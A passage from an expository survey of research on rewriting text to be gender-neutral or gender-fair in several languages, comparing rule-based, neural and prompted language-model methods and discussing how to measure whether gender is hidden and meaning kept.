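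Amrhein and colleagues rewrote gendered German as gender-fair German, which names all genders instead of leaving gender out. In "Schüler*in" ("pupil"), for example, an asterisk separates the stem from the feminine ending. They created training pairs by starting with gender-fair text and using round-trip translation to produce the gendered version. A program translates "Schüler*in" into English as "student", which doesn't mark gender, and then back into German as the masculine "Schüler". In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine generics. The researchers could therefore use the translation program's bias to create training data without grammar rules for German.

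Amrhein and colleagues copied only the gendered words from the translation into the original sentence, to keep the translation's other changes out of the training data. They then added more singular forms written by a language model and more feminine forms from a translation system they had tuned to produce them.

On 1,200 gendered sentences from German newspapers, the unchanged text had a word error rate of 20.56%. The basic version of the method lowered it to 17.95%, an elaborate rule-based program to 15.01%, and the full version of the method to 13.18%. The full version reduced errors much more on plurals (from 15.98% to 4.67%) than on singulars (from 24.06% to 19.69%). German articles and adjectives differ by gender only in the singular, so rewriting a singular noun requires changing more of the words around it.

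How the rules compare with the neural model depends on the mix of masculine and feminine forms in the text. Amrhein and colleagues balanced the two in their test, although the newspapers mostly used masculine forms. On masculine forms alone, the rules had an error rate of 7.81%, against 13.33% for the neural model. On feminine forms, the rules had an error rate of 22.22%, slightly worse than leaving the text unchanged. The rules might well be the better choice for ordinary news text.

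### Errors or bias?

An error rate of 13% is high enough for readers to notice. Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that six German paragraphs were gender-fair. Each paragraph was shown in its original form or as rewritten by either the model or a person. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and the human versions 3.98.

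Scores for individual texts varied widely around the average. The model's version of a leaflet for a contraceptive pill scored 3.71, while its version of the rules of a card game scored 1.86. In the card game rules, it left most of the masculine pronouns in place and wrote "der nächste Spieler*innen", which combines a singular article with a plural noun.

Most volunteers still preferred gender-fair text with errors, with 68% disagreeing that they would rather have an error-free text without gender-fair wording. They came from groups that campaign against gender discrimination, and 82 of them were non-binary, so the figure is weak evidence about German speakers in general. Amrhein and colleagues chose these groups as the people most likely to want such a program. They asked the volunteers about fairness, but not about whether the rewritten text kept its meaning.

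### Readers become a readership

*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaces French masculine plurals with collective nouns. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" ("The avid readership funds the newspaper"). "Lectorat" is grammatically masculine, but this doesn't indicate the readers' gender, just as the feminine noun "police" doesn't indicate the officers' gender.

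The system depends on a dictionary of 315 collective nouns. Of these, 164 are words for the speakers of a language, such as "anglophonie", which leaves at most 151 for more everyday groups. After a collective noun replaces the original noun, the rules have to make the article, adjectives and verbs singular and give them the right gender. About a quarter of these words still came out wrong.

Doyen and Todirascu also trained two small neural models on the rules' output, and tried different prompts with Claude 3 Opus, a language model from early 2024. They compared the results with 500 sentences they had neutralised by hand, half from Wikipedia and half from the European Parliament. BLEU, like GLEU, measures how much wording two texts share.

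| Method | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.5% | 81.8 |
| Rules | 3.9% | 92.9 |
| Neural model (T5) | 5.5% | 90.2 |
| Neural model (M2M100) | 5.4% | 90.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, no dictionary | 12.3% | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus, given the collective noun | 4.5% | 93.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 10.1% | 85.3 |

(The published average for the rules is 3.81%, but the figures for the two halves of the test, 4.03% and 3.81%, average 3.9%.)

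The English model of Vanmassenhove and colleagues outperformed the rules used to create its training data, but the French models did not. The French rules made many more mistakes, and a model can't easily average out mistakes that are frequent in its training data.

Claude scored very low without the dictionary, partly because the test had only one reference version of each sentence, so a good neutral wording counted as wrong if it used a different noun. Telling Claude which noun to use removed most of that disadvantage. But Claude also made real errors when it chose its own wording, such as turning a king's debt to "the merchants" of Lübeck into a debt to "the business". When asked only to correct the grammar of the rules' output, it also changed a hidden "rebellion" back into hidden "rebels", in the masculine plural.

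Collective nouns can also change the facts. In one sentence, Niger's army regrets the loss of an armoured vehicle that soldiers from Niger destroyed. The rules replaced the soldiers with "the army", so the army now regrets a loss it caused itself. Replacing "readers" with "readership" in "The readers disagreed with each other" would be just as awkward.

Italian researchers have placed fewer limits on how language models rewrite text. Piergentili and colleagues' longer prompt lists several strategies, including collective nouns, impersonal phrases, relative clauses with "chi" ("whoever") and nouns with one form for every gender. They scored neutrality and similarity of meaning separately because word error rates would penalise the restructuring that neutral Italian needs. General models with freely available weights did better than the one existing program built for the task. Smaller models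 that the researchers trained on neutral rewrites matched or beat the best of the general models.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that, in other Italian tests, models that found no elegant neutral wording sometimes copied the sentence unchanged or relied heavily on the word "persona" ("person"). One example replaces "ricercatori" ("researchers") with "persone che lavorano" ("people who work"), which is neutral but no longer mentions research.

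### Letting the user choose

People don't always want neutral wording. Arabic marks gender even in many sentences about "I" and "you", so a translation program that isn't told who is talking has to guess. In *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) let users state the gender of the speaker and the listener. In "I am glad to know you", a man says "saʿīd" for "glad" and a woman says "saʿīda". "You" is the ending "-kum" for a group of men and "-kunna" for a group of women. These choices give four versions of the sentence, and their program can produce any of them.

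It works in three steps:

1. A classifier labels each word as masculine, feminine or neither, and says whether it refers to the speaker or the listener.
2. The program rewrites the words that don't match the users' choice. It looks first in a table of known pairs, then tries a grammar-based word generator, and finally a small neural network that spells out new forms letter by letter.
3. These methods often give several candidates, so a language model picks the most natural complete sentence.

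Alhafni and colleagues trained and tested it on a corpus of 80,326 sentences from subtitles. They scored its edits with $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision $P$ (the share of its changes that were right) than to recall $R$ (the share of the necessary changes that it made):

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The program scored 88.4, with a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 86.7%. On a separate set of sentences, it scored 88.3, compared with 79.1 for the best single neural model that did the whole task at once. In two thirds of the sentences with errors, the classifier mislabelled a word in the first step.

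Alhafni and colleagues' program can also correct Google Translate's Arabic output. Google's translations scored 13.59 on BLEU when the correct version had a man speaking to a man, but 10.96 for a woman speaking to a woman. Rewriting raised the scores to 13.71 and 13.23, removing most of the difference. The program still made more mistakes when the target included women, with 448 faulty sentences for two women and 268 for two men.

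This swaps masculine and feminine forms rather than neutralising them. Alhafni and colleagues say they know of no published sociolinguistic research on non-binary forms in Arabic. In their corpus, they treat "my husband" as compatible with a speaker of either gender, avoiding the common assumption that the speaker is a woman.

### What each neutral form leaves out

Someone who wants neutral text has to choose among several forms, and each has a cost.

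| Form | Example | Whom it includes | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular "they" | "They are a firefighter" | Everyone | Whether "they" is one person or several |
| Paired form | "Studentinnen und Studenten" | Women and men | Adds a claim that both are present |
| Star, colon or underscore | "Student*innen" | Everyone | Departs from standard spelling |
| Neutral noun | "Studierende" ("those studying") | Everyone | Sometimes part of the meaning |
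| Collective noun | "le lectorat" | Everyone in the group | The individuals and their number |

Singular "they" is the least intrusive of these because it changes only a few words, but it makes people harder to tell apart. The WinoBias+ test set contains the sentence "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." "She" would identify the job-seeker if only one of the two were a woman, but "they" could still mean the labourer, the editor or both. Sun and colleagues excluded sentences about more than one person because of this ambiguity. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that language models also often struggle with a word that can be singular or plural.

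German has no settled equivalent of singular "they". One German association for gender-neutral language recommends the new pronoun "en". *GRUFF* (2026) found that language models used the ordinary German pronouns reliably but had mixed results with new ones, especially "en".

Paired forms make women visible but leave out non-binary people. According to Amrhein and colleagues, the capital I in "StudentInnen" and the slash in "Student/innen" do the same, while the star, colon and underscore include everyone. Replacing a masculine plural with a paired form can also make a sentence false, because "Spielerinnen und Spieler" (female and male players) implies that women were playing even if the team was all men.

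Neutral nouns may not lead readers to imagine a balanced group. In *The male bias can be attenuated in reading*, Tibblin, Granfeldt and colleagues (2023) gave French speakers a timed task that tested how easily they linked "the women" or "the men" to a group mentioned earlier. The masculine "les voisins" ("the neighbours") favoured men. The full pair, "les voisines et voisins", was balanced, and the contracted "les voisin·es" slightly favoured women. The collective "le voisinage" ("the neighbourhood") slightly favoured men, but much less than the masculine did. The role nouns tested had no strong gender stereotype, so the results may differ for words like "nurses" and "soldiers".

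Language models show a similar pattern. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), masculine references remained the most likely after every form in a German model, although inclusive forms made feminine and neutral ones more likely. In *Prompting LLM with gender-inclusive language*, five models asked to name celebrities in French named more women and non-binary people when the request used inclusive wording.

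For a program that hides gender, paired and starred forms work as well as neutral ones if it uses them for everybody. For inclusive writing, the choice depends on whether the writer wants to mention women explicitly or avoid mentioning gender, and on which forms people accept. Doyen and Todirascu chose collective nouns partly because French speakers object to them less than to new punctuation. The German instructions in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) likewise tell a model to try neutral nouns first and to use the star only if the user has already used it.

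### When "they" is the wrong word

Misgendering means referring to someone with words that don't fit their gender, and "they" can misgender someone just as "he" or "she" can. If a transgender woman writes "she" in her own biography, a program that changes it to "they" removes a word she chose. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' program can't make exceptions for one person in a sentence, so it would neutralise her pronouns along with everyone else's.

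Amrhein and colleagues defend rewriting even pronouns that refer to specific people. They argue that the "he" in a text may be a mistake, for instance if a translation program guessed the gender when translating from a language with genderless pronouns. This is a good reason to neutralise machine translations but a poor one to neutralise human-written biographies.

One of their test paragraphs is a German news report about the actor Ezra Miller, who uses "they" in English. The report calls Miller "er" ("he") throughout. The model changed one "er" to "er*sie" and left the others, so Miller was still misgendered. It also changed the word for a female visitor, "Besucherin", to "Besucher*in", although the report gave no reason to doubt her gender.

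*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Negri and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its test set for translation from English into Italian, German, Spanish and Greek. Half of the English sentences leave a person's gender open and are best translated neutrally, while the other half state the gender, which the translation should keep. The language models tested could recognise when neutral wording was appropriate, but could not produce it consistently.

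The purpose of the rewrite also matters. An applicant may agree to be called "they" in an anonymous hiring round where every candidate is, but a newspaper that used "they" only for transgender people whose pronouns it knew would be singling them out.

People who do use "they" face the opposite problem, because later software may add a gender. *ProText* (2026) tested language models that rewrote or summarised longer texts. The models misgendered people less than 5% of the time when the original used "he" or "she", but often when it used "they" or no pronoun. They tended to call nurses "she" and doctors "he", and chose "he" more often than "she" for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker".

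## Can rewriting remove stereotyped wording as well as pronouns?

Pronoun rules would turn "She daydreams about being a doctor" into "They daydream about being a doctor", and "He pursues his dream of being a doctor" into "They pursue their dream of being a doctor". The gendered pronouns are gone, but one person is still only dreaming while the other is working towards a career. If a collection of texts mostly describes women in the first way and men in the second, a classifier can still infer gender from the verbs.

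The two original sentences come from Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020), in *PowerTransformer*, who built a program that changes the verbs.

### From daydreaming to pursuing

Verbs imply how much agency and power their subjects have. Agency is how active and decisive the subject seems, and power is how much authority the subject seems to have. "Ana strutted" gives Ana more agency than "Ana wandered". In earlier research on film scripts, members of the same team found that writers gave female characters significantly less power and agency than male ones.

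PowerTransformer raises or lowers a character's agency. It has no parallel data to learn from, so it learns from exercises made out of ordinary text:

1. The program removes the verbs that mark agency from sentences in short stories, and an encoder and decoder learn to rebuild the originals.
2. The same network also trains on paraphrases from a different kind of text. Filling in missing verbs would teach it to change only one word, and the paraphrases teach it to change more.
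3. When it rewrites a sentence, the program again removes the verbs, then makes verbs with the desired level of agency more likely.

The last step is called boosting. With $o_w$ for the network's ordinary score for a word $w$, one can write it as

$$p(w) \propto \exp(o_w + \beta\, a_w)$$

where $a_w$ is 1 for verbs with the desired agency and 0 for all other words, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The bonus multiplies a verb's odds against an unboosted word by $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 3$, for example, a verb that was ten times less likely than "daydreams" becomes about twice as likely.

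In automatic and human evaluations, the program did better than existing methods from related tasks. The paraphrase training and the boosting both improved the results significantly. Ma and colleagues then used the program to raise the agency of the female characters in the film scripts. This reversed the original bias, leaving the women with substantially more agency than the men.

This kind of rewriting would hide a character's gender only if it stopped when men and women were equal, because a reversed difference between them can still reveal gender. The project's web page, *Controllable Debiasing*, calls the film test a pilot study and says that nobody should rewrite a whole film automatically without human supervision.

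The program also changes what happens in a story. It replaced "headed home" with "stayed home", and "failing" science class with "taking" it. Someone who daydreams about being a doctor may never have applied to medical school. Ma and colleagues do not aim to preserve the full meaning. They don't need to for their main use, helping authors revise stories, because a novelist can decide that a character pursues her dream. In a reference letter or a biography, the same edit could introduce a false statement.

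Another limit is that agency doesn't depend only on individual words. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) gives an example of two texts that clearly differ in agency, although a search using standard word lists finds no relevant words in either. A classifier trained on 3,724 labelled sentences was much better at detecting agency, with 91.69% accuracy. A program that replaces verbs from a list would probably miss many of these differences.

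### "Some people just aren't that funny"

Some sentences state a stereotype outright. In *From Pink and Blue to a Rainbow Hue!*, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 5,230 sexist English sentences and had people write a neutral revision of each. The sentences came from three existing collections: 2,794 from a collection of sexist tweets, 1,809 from tweets found by searching for "call me sexist, but", and 627 from examples of sexism at work.

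The GENRE dataset is easy to confuse with GeNRe, the French system by Doyen and Todirascu. GENRE contains a revision of "Women can't park", but GeNRe would not change the French equivalent because it deals only with masculine plurals.

| Original | Revision in GENRE | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicks just aren't that funny." | "Some people just aren't that funny." | A claim about women became a claim about some people |
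| "Women can't park." | "Some individuals struggle with parking." | The same |
| "Women's sexual desires are less intense than men's." | "People's sexual desires can vary in intensity." | A comparison became a truism |
| "Just dress sexy and you will sign any contract." | "Just dress confidently and you will sign any contract." | The advice is different |

Singh and colleagues define a neutral revision as one that removes gendered language or stereotypes while keeping the overall context and meaning. The first pair shows how hard it is to do both. Changing "Chicks just aren't that funny" to "Some people just aren't that funny" removes a generalisation about women and leaves only the claim that unfunny people exist, which nearly everyone who rejects the original would accept. A paraphrase ought to be true in the same circumstances as the original, so this revision fails as a paraphrase.

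The revision of "Chicks just aren't that funny" keeps the topic and the disparaging tone but drops the claim, which is about gender. Replacing "fireman" with "firefighter" doesn't cause this problem, because the sentence is about someone's job and their gender is incidental.

Whether a change in meaning matters depends on the use. Someone who wants suggestions for a draft can reject a revision that says something else. If a website changed the meaning of users' posts without saying so, it would attribute to them opinions they had never expressed, and it could also hide evidence of harassment. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that neutralising may alter an author's intentions, and say that readers should know when an AI system has modified a text.

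The quality ratings don't settle the question. Three annotators with doctorates each revised a separate share of the sentences, then rated one another's work from 1 to 5. The revisions averaged 4.15 for fluency and 3.96 for adequacy, where 4 means the revision kept most of the meaning. The raters had all followed the same instructions to remove gender, so they may have been more forgiving of lost claims than the original writers would have been.

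Singh and colleagues also trained a rewriter, GENETT, on the dataset. It stores typical patterns of biased and neutral text in separate "codebooks" and uses them to shift a sentence from one kind towards the other. Its output scored 54.1 on BLEU against the human revisions, compared with 48.5 for the best of ten earlier methods. BART, the general language model on which GENETT is built, scored 51.4 without the codebooks, so just over half of the improvement seems to come from the stronger base model. Human evaluators gave GENETT's rewrites 3.41 for adequacy on a scale from 0 to 5, the highest score of the methods compared.

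Singh and colleagues also compared GENETT with ChatGPT-3.5, giving ChatGPT their definition and the pair about "chicks" as an example. In one case, ChatGPT changed an insult about a woman's face to "I'm going to miss their neutral expression." They count "their" as an error because it seems to refer to somebody else, yet they advise annotators to replace "she" with "they". The dataset is inconsistent about whether a neutral revision should remove the gender of the person described or only the insult.

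### Adding a comment instead

Singh and colleagues call GENRE the first dataset of its kind, but a Chinese one with the same basic design is older. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CORGI-PM*, published about 5,200 biased Chinese sentences with human revisions, along with 22,500 unbiased ones. (Their advertised total of 32,900 is higher, at least partly because it counts a sentence more than once if it has several kinds of bias.)

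To find candidates, they gave each word a bias score based on its vector:

$$b(w) = \vec{w} \cdot \left(\vec{\text{she}} - \vec{\text{he}}\right)$$

A positive score means the word is closer to "she", and a negative score means it is closer to "he". The researchers searched large text collections for sentences containing words with extreme scores, then scored the sentences in a similar way. Six trained annotators, half of them women, decided which sentences were biased. They sorted the bias into three types: stereotyped activities and careers, stereotyped descriptions, and openly stated attitudes about gender.

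The annotators revised sentences in three main ways:

- They replaced gendered words for people, so a "cleaning woman" became a "cleaner".
- They replaced gendered descriptions, so a "handsome" man became "good-looking", and sand dunes as serene "as a maiden" were simply serene.
- If they couldn't neutralise a sentence directly, they left it as it was and added a comment.

The third method avoids the problem with "Some people just aren't that funny" because it keeps the original claim and shows the reader that someone objects to it. However, the stereotype remains, so a program trained on the text would still learn from the biased sentence. A comment also would not hide gender.

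Comments can also miss the writer's point. One sentence reads "I want the world, and the world then belonged to the men." The annotators added that the world should belong to people regardless of gender, but the writer was describing an inequality and may well have been complaining about it. Another revision removed the gender from a description of a team made up entirely of male science and engineering students. If the team really was all male, somebody studying inequality would want to keep that fact.

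Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, and asked people to rate the rewrites from 1 to 7 for gender bias and fluency. A version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on the Chinese pairs, scored 0.69 for bias and 6.32 for fluency. A version with 175 billion parameters, only told to eliminate the bias, scored 0.96 and 5.25, and changed mostly pronouns and adjectives. These results suggest that good examples can matter more than size, but the bias scores need explaining, since an average on a 1-to-7 scale can't be below 1.

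### Finding the bias first

In 2025, a Chinese research competition used this dataset to test systems that detect biased sentences, classify the bias and rewrite the sentences. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that finished fourth. It uses Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with adapters trained for the task. Six versions of the model, each trained on a different mixture of the data, vote on the type of bias. For the rewrite, the system prompts the model with the predicted type and instructions to replace words, rephrase or comment, and to leave unbiased sentences alone.

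Its detector found 99% of the biased sentences, but only 56.6% of the sentences it flagged were biased. The published scores fit a test with 100 biased and 100 unbiased sentences, in which case the detector wrongly flagged 76 of the unbiased ones. Its F1 score was 0.720, not far above the 0.667 that a program would get by calling every sentence biased. The winning system was much more selective and scored 0.850.

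False alarms matter more for stereotypes than for pronouns. A needless change from "she" to "they" usually leaves the rest of a sentence intact, but a program that wrongly detects a stereotype may rewrite an accurate description. The instruction to leave unbiased sentences alone offers some protection, but the same model has to identify those sentences.

The rewriting scores are weak evidence about bias because they average three measures of overlap with a human revision. Wu and colleagues scored 0.265, against 0.294 for the winner. On BLEU alone, which runs from 0 to 1, none of the top four teams scored above 0.013, while GPT-3 had scored between 0.288 and 0.776 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Such a large gap suggests that the competition calculated BLEU differently. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a scorer designed for English might treat a whole clause as one word. The published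 scores include no human judgment of whether the rewrites were less biased.

### Prompts and neurons

General language models can follow instructions to avoid stereotypes, but the instructions don't always help. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* tested ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 on writing biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. The models' texts showed greater differences in agency between social groups than human-written texts did. Simple prompts asking the models to avoid these differences often increased them.

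An alternative is to change what happens inside the model. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for individual "neurons" related to gender. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of these small units. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text it processes. The method leaves the prompt unchanged and switches off some of the neurons while the model is writing.

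They first ran feminine, masculine and neutral sentences through the model and recorded the activations. For each neuron and each gender category $g$, they calculated how much the average activation $\mu_g$ differed from the average for the other two categories, $\mu_{\neg g}$, relative to the usual variation $\sigma$:

$$d_g = \frac{\mu_g - \mu_{\neg g}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_{\neg g}^2)/2}}$$

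For example, a neuron counted as feminine if feminine sentences gave it a high enough value on this score and two similar ones, and a higher value than the other categories did. To produce feminine text, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons and kept the feminine ones.

The sentences came from two datasets. For the larger one, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences per category, each with one gendered or neutral noun and a matching pronoun. The smaller one, with 4,176 sentences in total, started from sentences about people with stereotyped traits. Llama 3.3 wrote the neutral versions, following a prompt to change stereotyped adjectives as well as pronouns. The examples in the prompt were "daring boy" to "adventurous child" and "emotional woman" to "sentimental person". "Sentimental" is hardly less stereotyped than "emotional", so some of the supposedly neutral sentences probably still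 contain implicit gender cues.

You et al. instructed the models to put a sentence into a feminine, masculine or neutral "tone" while keeping its meaning. They compared the results of this prompt alone with those of the same prompt when neurons were also switched off. The table shows the share of output words that matched the requested gender in the larger dataset.

| Model and requested gender | Prompt alone | Prompt and intervention |
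|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, feminine | 7.98% | 8.15% |
| Qwen 2.5, masculine | 5.91% | 5.93% |
| Qwen 2.5, neutral | 14.19% | 14.42% |
| Llama 3.1, feminine | 7.55% | 8.44% |
| Llama 3.1, masculine | 13.22% | 13.55% |
| Llama 3.1, neutral | 22.44% | 22.13% |

Most of these changes are tiny, and for neutral text, one model improved slightly while the other got slightly worse. Two earlier methods of choosing neurons often did far more damage. When Llama was supposed to write neutral text, one reduced its share of neutral words from 22.44% to 12.02%. You et al.'s method is more precise, but one of its reported successes is a mistake. They report that feminine words in Llama's masculine text fell by 0.65 percentage points, whereas their own figures show a rise from 0.89% to 1.54%.

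The method looks better in human ratings. Two annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which text, judged 200 outputs from each. On average, they said that 86% of the outputs from the prompt alone expressed only the requested gender, compared with 97% with the intervention. The share that kept the overall idea fell from 96% to 93%, though the annotators disagreed about the intervention's outputs (one said 100%, the other 86%).

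The prompt may have made it easier for the intervention to outperform prompting alone. It included instructions to avoid gendered terms unless necessary and to prefer nouns and pronouns of the requested gender, which conflict when the requested text is feminine or masculine. With the prompt alone, the model wrote "The police said she would take care of her duties", a reasonable compromise, while with the intervention it wrote "policewoman".

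Some of the other rewrites made with the intervention contain errors. In one original sentence, a fireman "rescued the child and carried him to safety". In the feminine version, a woman firefighter rescues "the girl", so the child's gender changes as well. In the neutral version, the firefighter "rescued the child escape", whereas the prompt alone had produced a correct sentence.

The word counts don't measure stereotyped wording. They cover only pronouns, titles, family words and job titles, so a text could call every woman gentle and every man decisive without changing the counts. You et al. acknowledge that word lists may miss subtler bias. The neurons they found were also concentrated in the early layers (for the larger dataset, 78% were in the first six of Qwen's 28 layers), where they think the models handle cues such as pronouns and gendered job titles. Switching off those neurons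 would probably not stop a model from using stereotyped verbs, such as writing that a woman daydreams and a man pursues.

### Rewrites that add a gender

A rewriter can also add gender cues to a text that had none. Language models add both implicit cues, such as the word "dedicated" in a biography, and explicit ones, which *ProText* measures.

The dataset contains 640 short English texts, about 66 words long on average, by 100 people from Ireland, India and the United States. Each text is about one main person, and the researchers specified three things for the writer:

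- How the text refers to the person: by name (200 texts), occupation (180), title (130) or family word (130).
- Whether that word is stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither.
- Whether the pronouns are "he", "she", "they" or absent.

The texts can be used to test summaries as well as rewrites, but the published test covers only rewrites. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text in a journalistic style and again in a humorous one, for a total of 2,560 rewrites. Another language model identified the pronouns in each, and the researchers checked its answers. A rewrite failed if it introduced a gendered pronoun that wasn't in the original, or changed a gendered word to the other gender. Keeping the original pronouns, using "they" or using no pronouns all counted as correct.

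The models mainly failed on texts with "they" or no pronoun. In one, a social worker of unstated gender visits to discuss making a house accessible for a grandmother. Gemini's humorous version called the social worker "the nice lady" and mentioned "her presence". In another text, a colleague says of Mrs Thompson, "they've got it all locked down". GPT-4o kept "they" inside the quotation but wrote "she" everywhere else.

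The second example is less clear-cut because "Mrs" already states a gender, so a model that writes "she" follows one explicit cue over another. Such conflicts may partly explain why titles and family words had the highest error rates. The social worker example shows stereotyping more clearly, because only the occupation in the original suggests a woman.

The researchers separately counted assumptions the models made about other people, which affected 2.2% of the data. The models treated a writer who mentioned hunting or a visit to the barber as a man. In a text about Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband", apparently assuming that someone with a husband must be a woman.

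Some rewrites neutralised a gender stated in the original text. Gemini replaced "he" with "they" for a male florist and a male hairdresser. The researchers saw this only when the gender went against the job's stereotype or the job had no stereotype. They give only a few examples, but if the pattern is common, a model that seems to be using inclusive language could make a text more stereotyped by neutralising the gender of male hairdressers but not of female ones.

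Kotek, the first author, writes in a blog post that models have become less likely to misgender people but much more likely to assign a gender to someone who had none. Reviewers asked why the test didn't include more models and prompts, and she replies that she is confident the results would be the same. That is plausible for models of the same generation. But she ran the test in April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced both models she used, so the error rates may no longer apply.

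## How can anyone tell whether a rewrite has worked?

*ProText* tests for added pronouns, which a person can check one by one. It is harder to test whether a rewrite hides a writer's gender. A successful rewrite must also keep the meaning and read fluently. Meeting any two of these three requirements is easy, as three trivial programs show with the invented review "My husband and I loved the soup."

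| What the program does | Output | Gender hidden | Meaning kept | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | "My husband and I loved the soup." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prints the same sentence every time | "The food was good." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists the facts in broken English | "Soup eat: me, spouse. Both like much." | Yes | Yes | No |

### Good averages from useless output

A program can also fail on every sentence and still get good average scores. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built one to show this in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*. To make a sentence formal, it copies the sentence unchanged 40% of the time and otherwise prints a random formal sentence from the GYAFC collection. They compared its scores, out of 100, with those of two real programs, UNMT and DLSM.

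| Program | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Average of the three | Scored sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

By the average (a geometric mean), the useless program narrowly beats both real ones. The last column corrects this by multiplying the scores for each sentence $x$ before averaging over the test set $X$:

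$$J = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{ACC}(x)\cdot \text{SIM}(x)\cdot \text{FL}(x)$$

ACC is 1 if a classifier finds the target style and 0 if not, FL is 1 or 0 for fluency, and SIM measures similarity of meaning. A copied sentence now usually scores 0 because its style is wrong, and a random one scores little because its meaning is. Of 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only three combined their scores sentence by sentence. (They left gender out of their own experiments because they think changing it usually changes the meaning too.)

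In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) found another way to cheat. They replaced every output that a built-in classifier rejected with a copy of whichever accepted output shared the most wording with the input. This could raise style accuracy to 100% without lowering the usual score for meaning. They also retrained the same programs from scratch several times and found that accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points between runs, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may be luck.

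Rewriting programs trade one requirement against another, as Mir, Felbo and colleagues found for all three models they examined in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019). Comparing how well two programs keep meaning therefore makes little sense unless both hide gender about equally well.

### Measuring how well gender is hidden

The usual test is the accuracy of a gender classifier on the rewritten texts. Accuracy ignores how sure the classifier is, so some researchers add entropy. If the classifier gives probability $p$ that the author is a man, the entropy in bits is

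$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the classifier's prediction is 1 bit when both genders are equally likely ($p$ = 50%), 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. A simpler alternative is to count confident predictions, as Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick did with those above 75%.

Neither can replace accuracy. A classifier that is always 99% sure and wrong half the time has very low entropy, but its guesses are worthless. High entropy can mislead too, because a classifier may be unsure only because the rewritten text looks unlike anything in its training data.

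Accuracy also depends on the classifier's cut-off, the probability above which it labels a text male. Suppose that after rewriting, it rates every woman's text 55% to 70% likely to be by a man and every man's text 80% to 95%. With a cut-off of 50%, it labels everyone male, so its accuracy on balanced data is 50% and the rewriting seems to have hidden gender perfectly. But an observer who raises the cut-off to 75% can label every text correctly. Something like this may happen in practice, since Sourati and colleagues found that classifiers chose "male" more often after language models had rewritten a text, though the effect was small.

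A measure called AUC avoids the problem because it has no cut-off. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score $s$ than a randomly chosen woman:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{man}} > s_{\text{woman}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the groups, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them completely, as they would in the example above.

If a program tries to guess gender from rewritten text, its accuracy should be compared with what it would get by always guessing the more common gender. In the 8,992 references for medical trainees studied in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), 69% of the applicants were men, so a program that always answers "male" is right 69% of the time. Accuracy of 50% on these references would be strange, and wouldn't show that the rewrite had worked.

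A pooled score close to chance can also hide very different results for two groups. Duong and colleagues asked a language model for the sex of people in court judgments. The AUC was 0.98 for the first person named in each judgment but 0.32 for everyone else, because the model tended to answer with the first person's sex. Pooling the two groups gave 0.53, which suggests that the judgments reveal almost nothing about people's sex, even though nobody had yet tried to hide it.

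### Why flipping a label doesn't hide it

Take 1,000 rewritten texts, half by men and half by women, and suppose a classifier assigns 90% of them to the opposite gender. Its accuracy is 10%, which looks like a triumph. But an observer who knows this can reverse every guess and be right about 900 of the texts. If the classifier is right half the time, reversing its guesses also gives 50%, so the observer learns nothing from it. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ on balanced data, the observer can be right at a rate of

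$$\max(a,\ 1-a)$$

which is lowest at 50%. The best result for someone who wants to hide is therefore in the middle of the scale, although a table of results that treats lower accuracy as better will rank a program that flips the label above one that hides it.

Duong and colleagues' swapped medical cases show how this happens. Their score compares the probability $p$ that a language model gives the true sex with its guess $\pi$ before reading the text:

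$$d = \text{clip}\left(\frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

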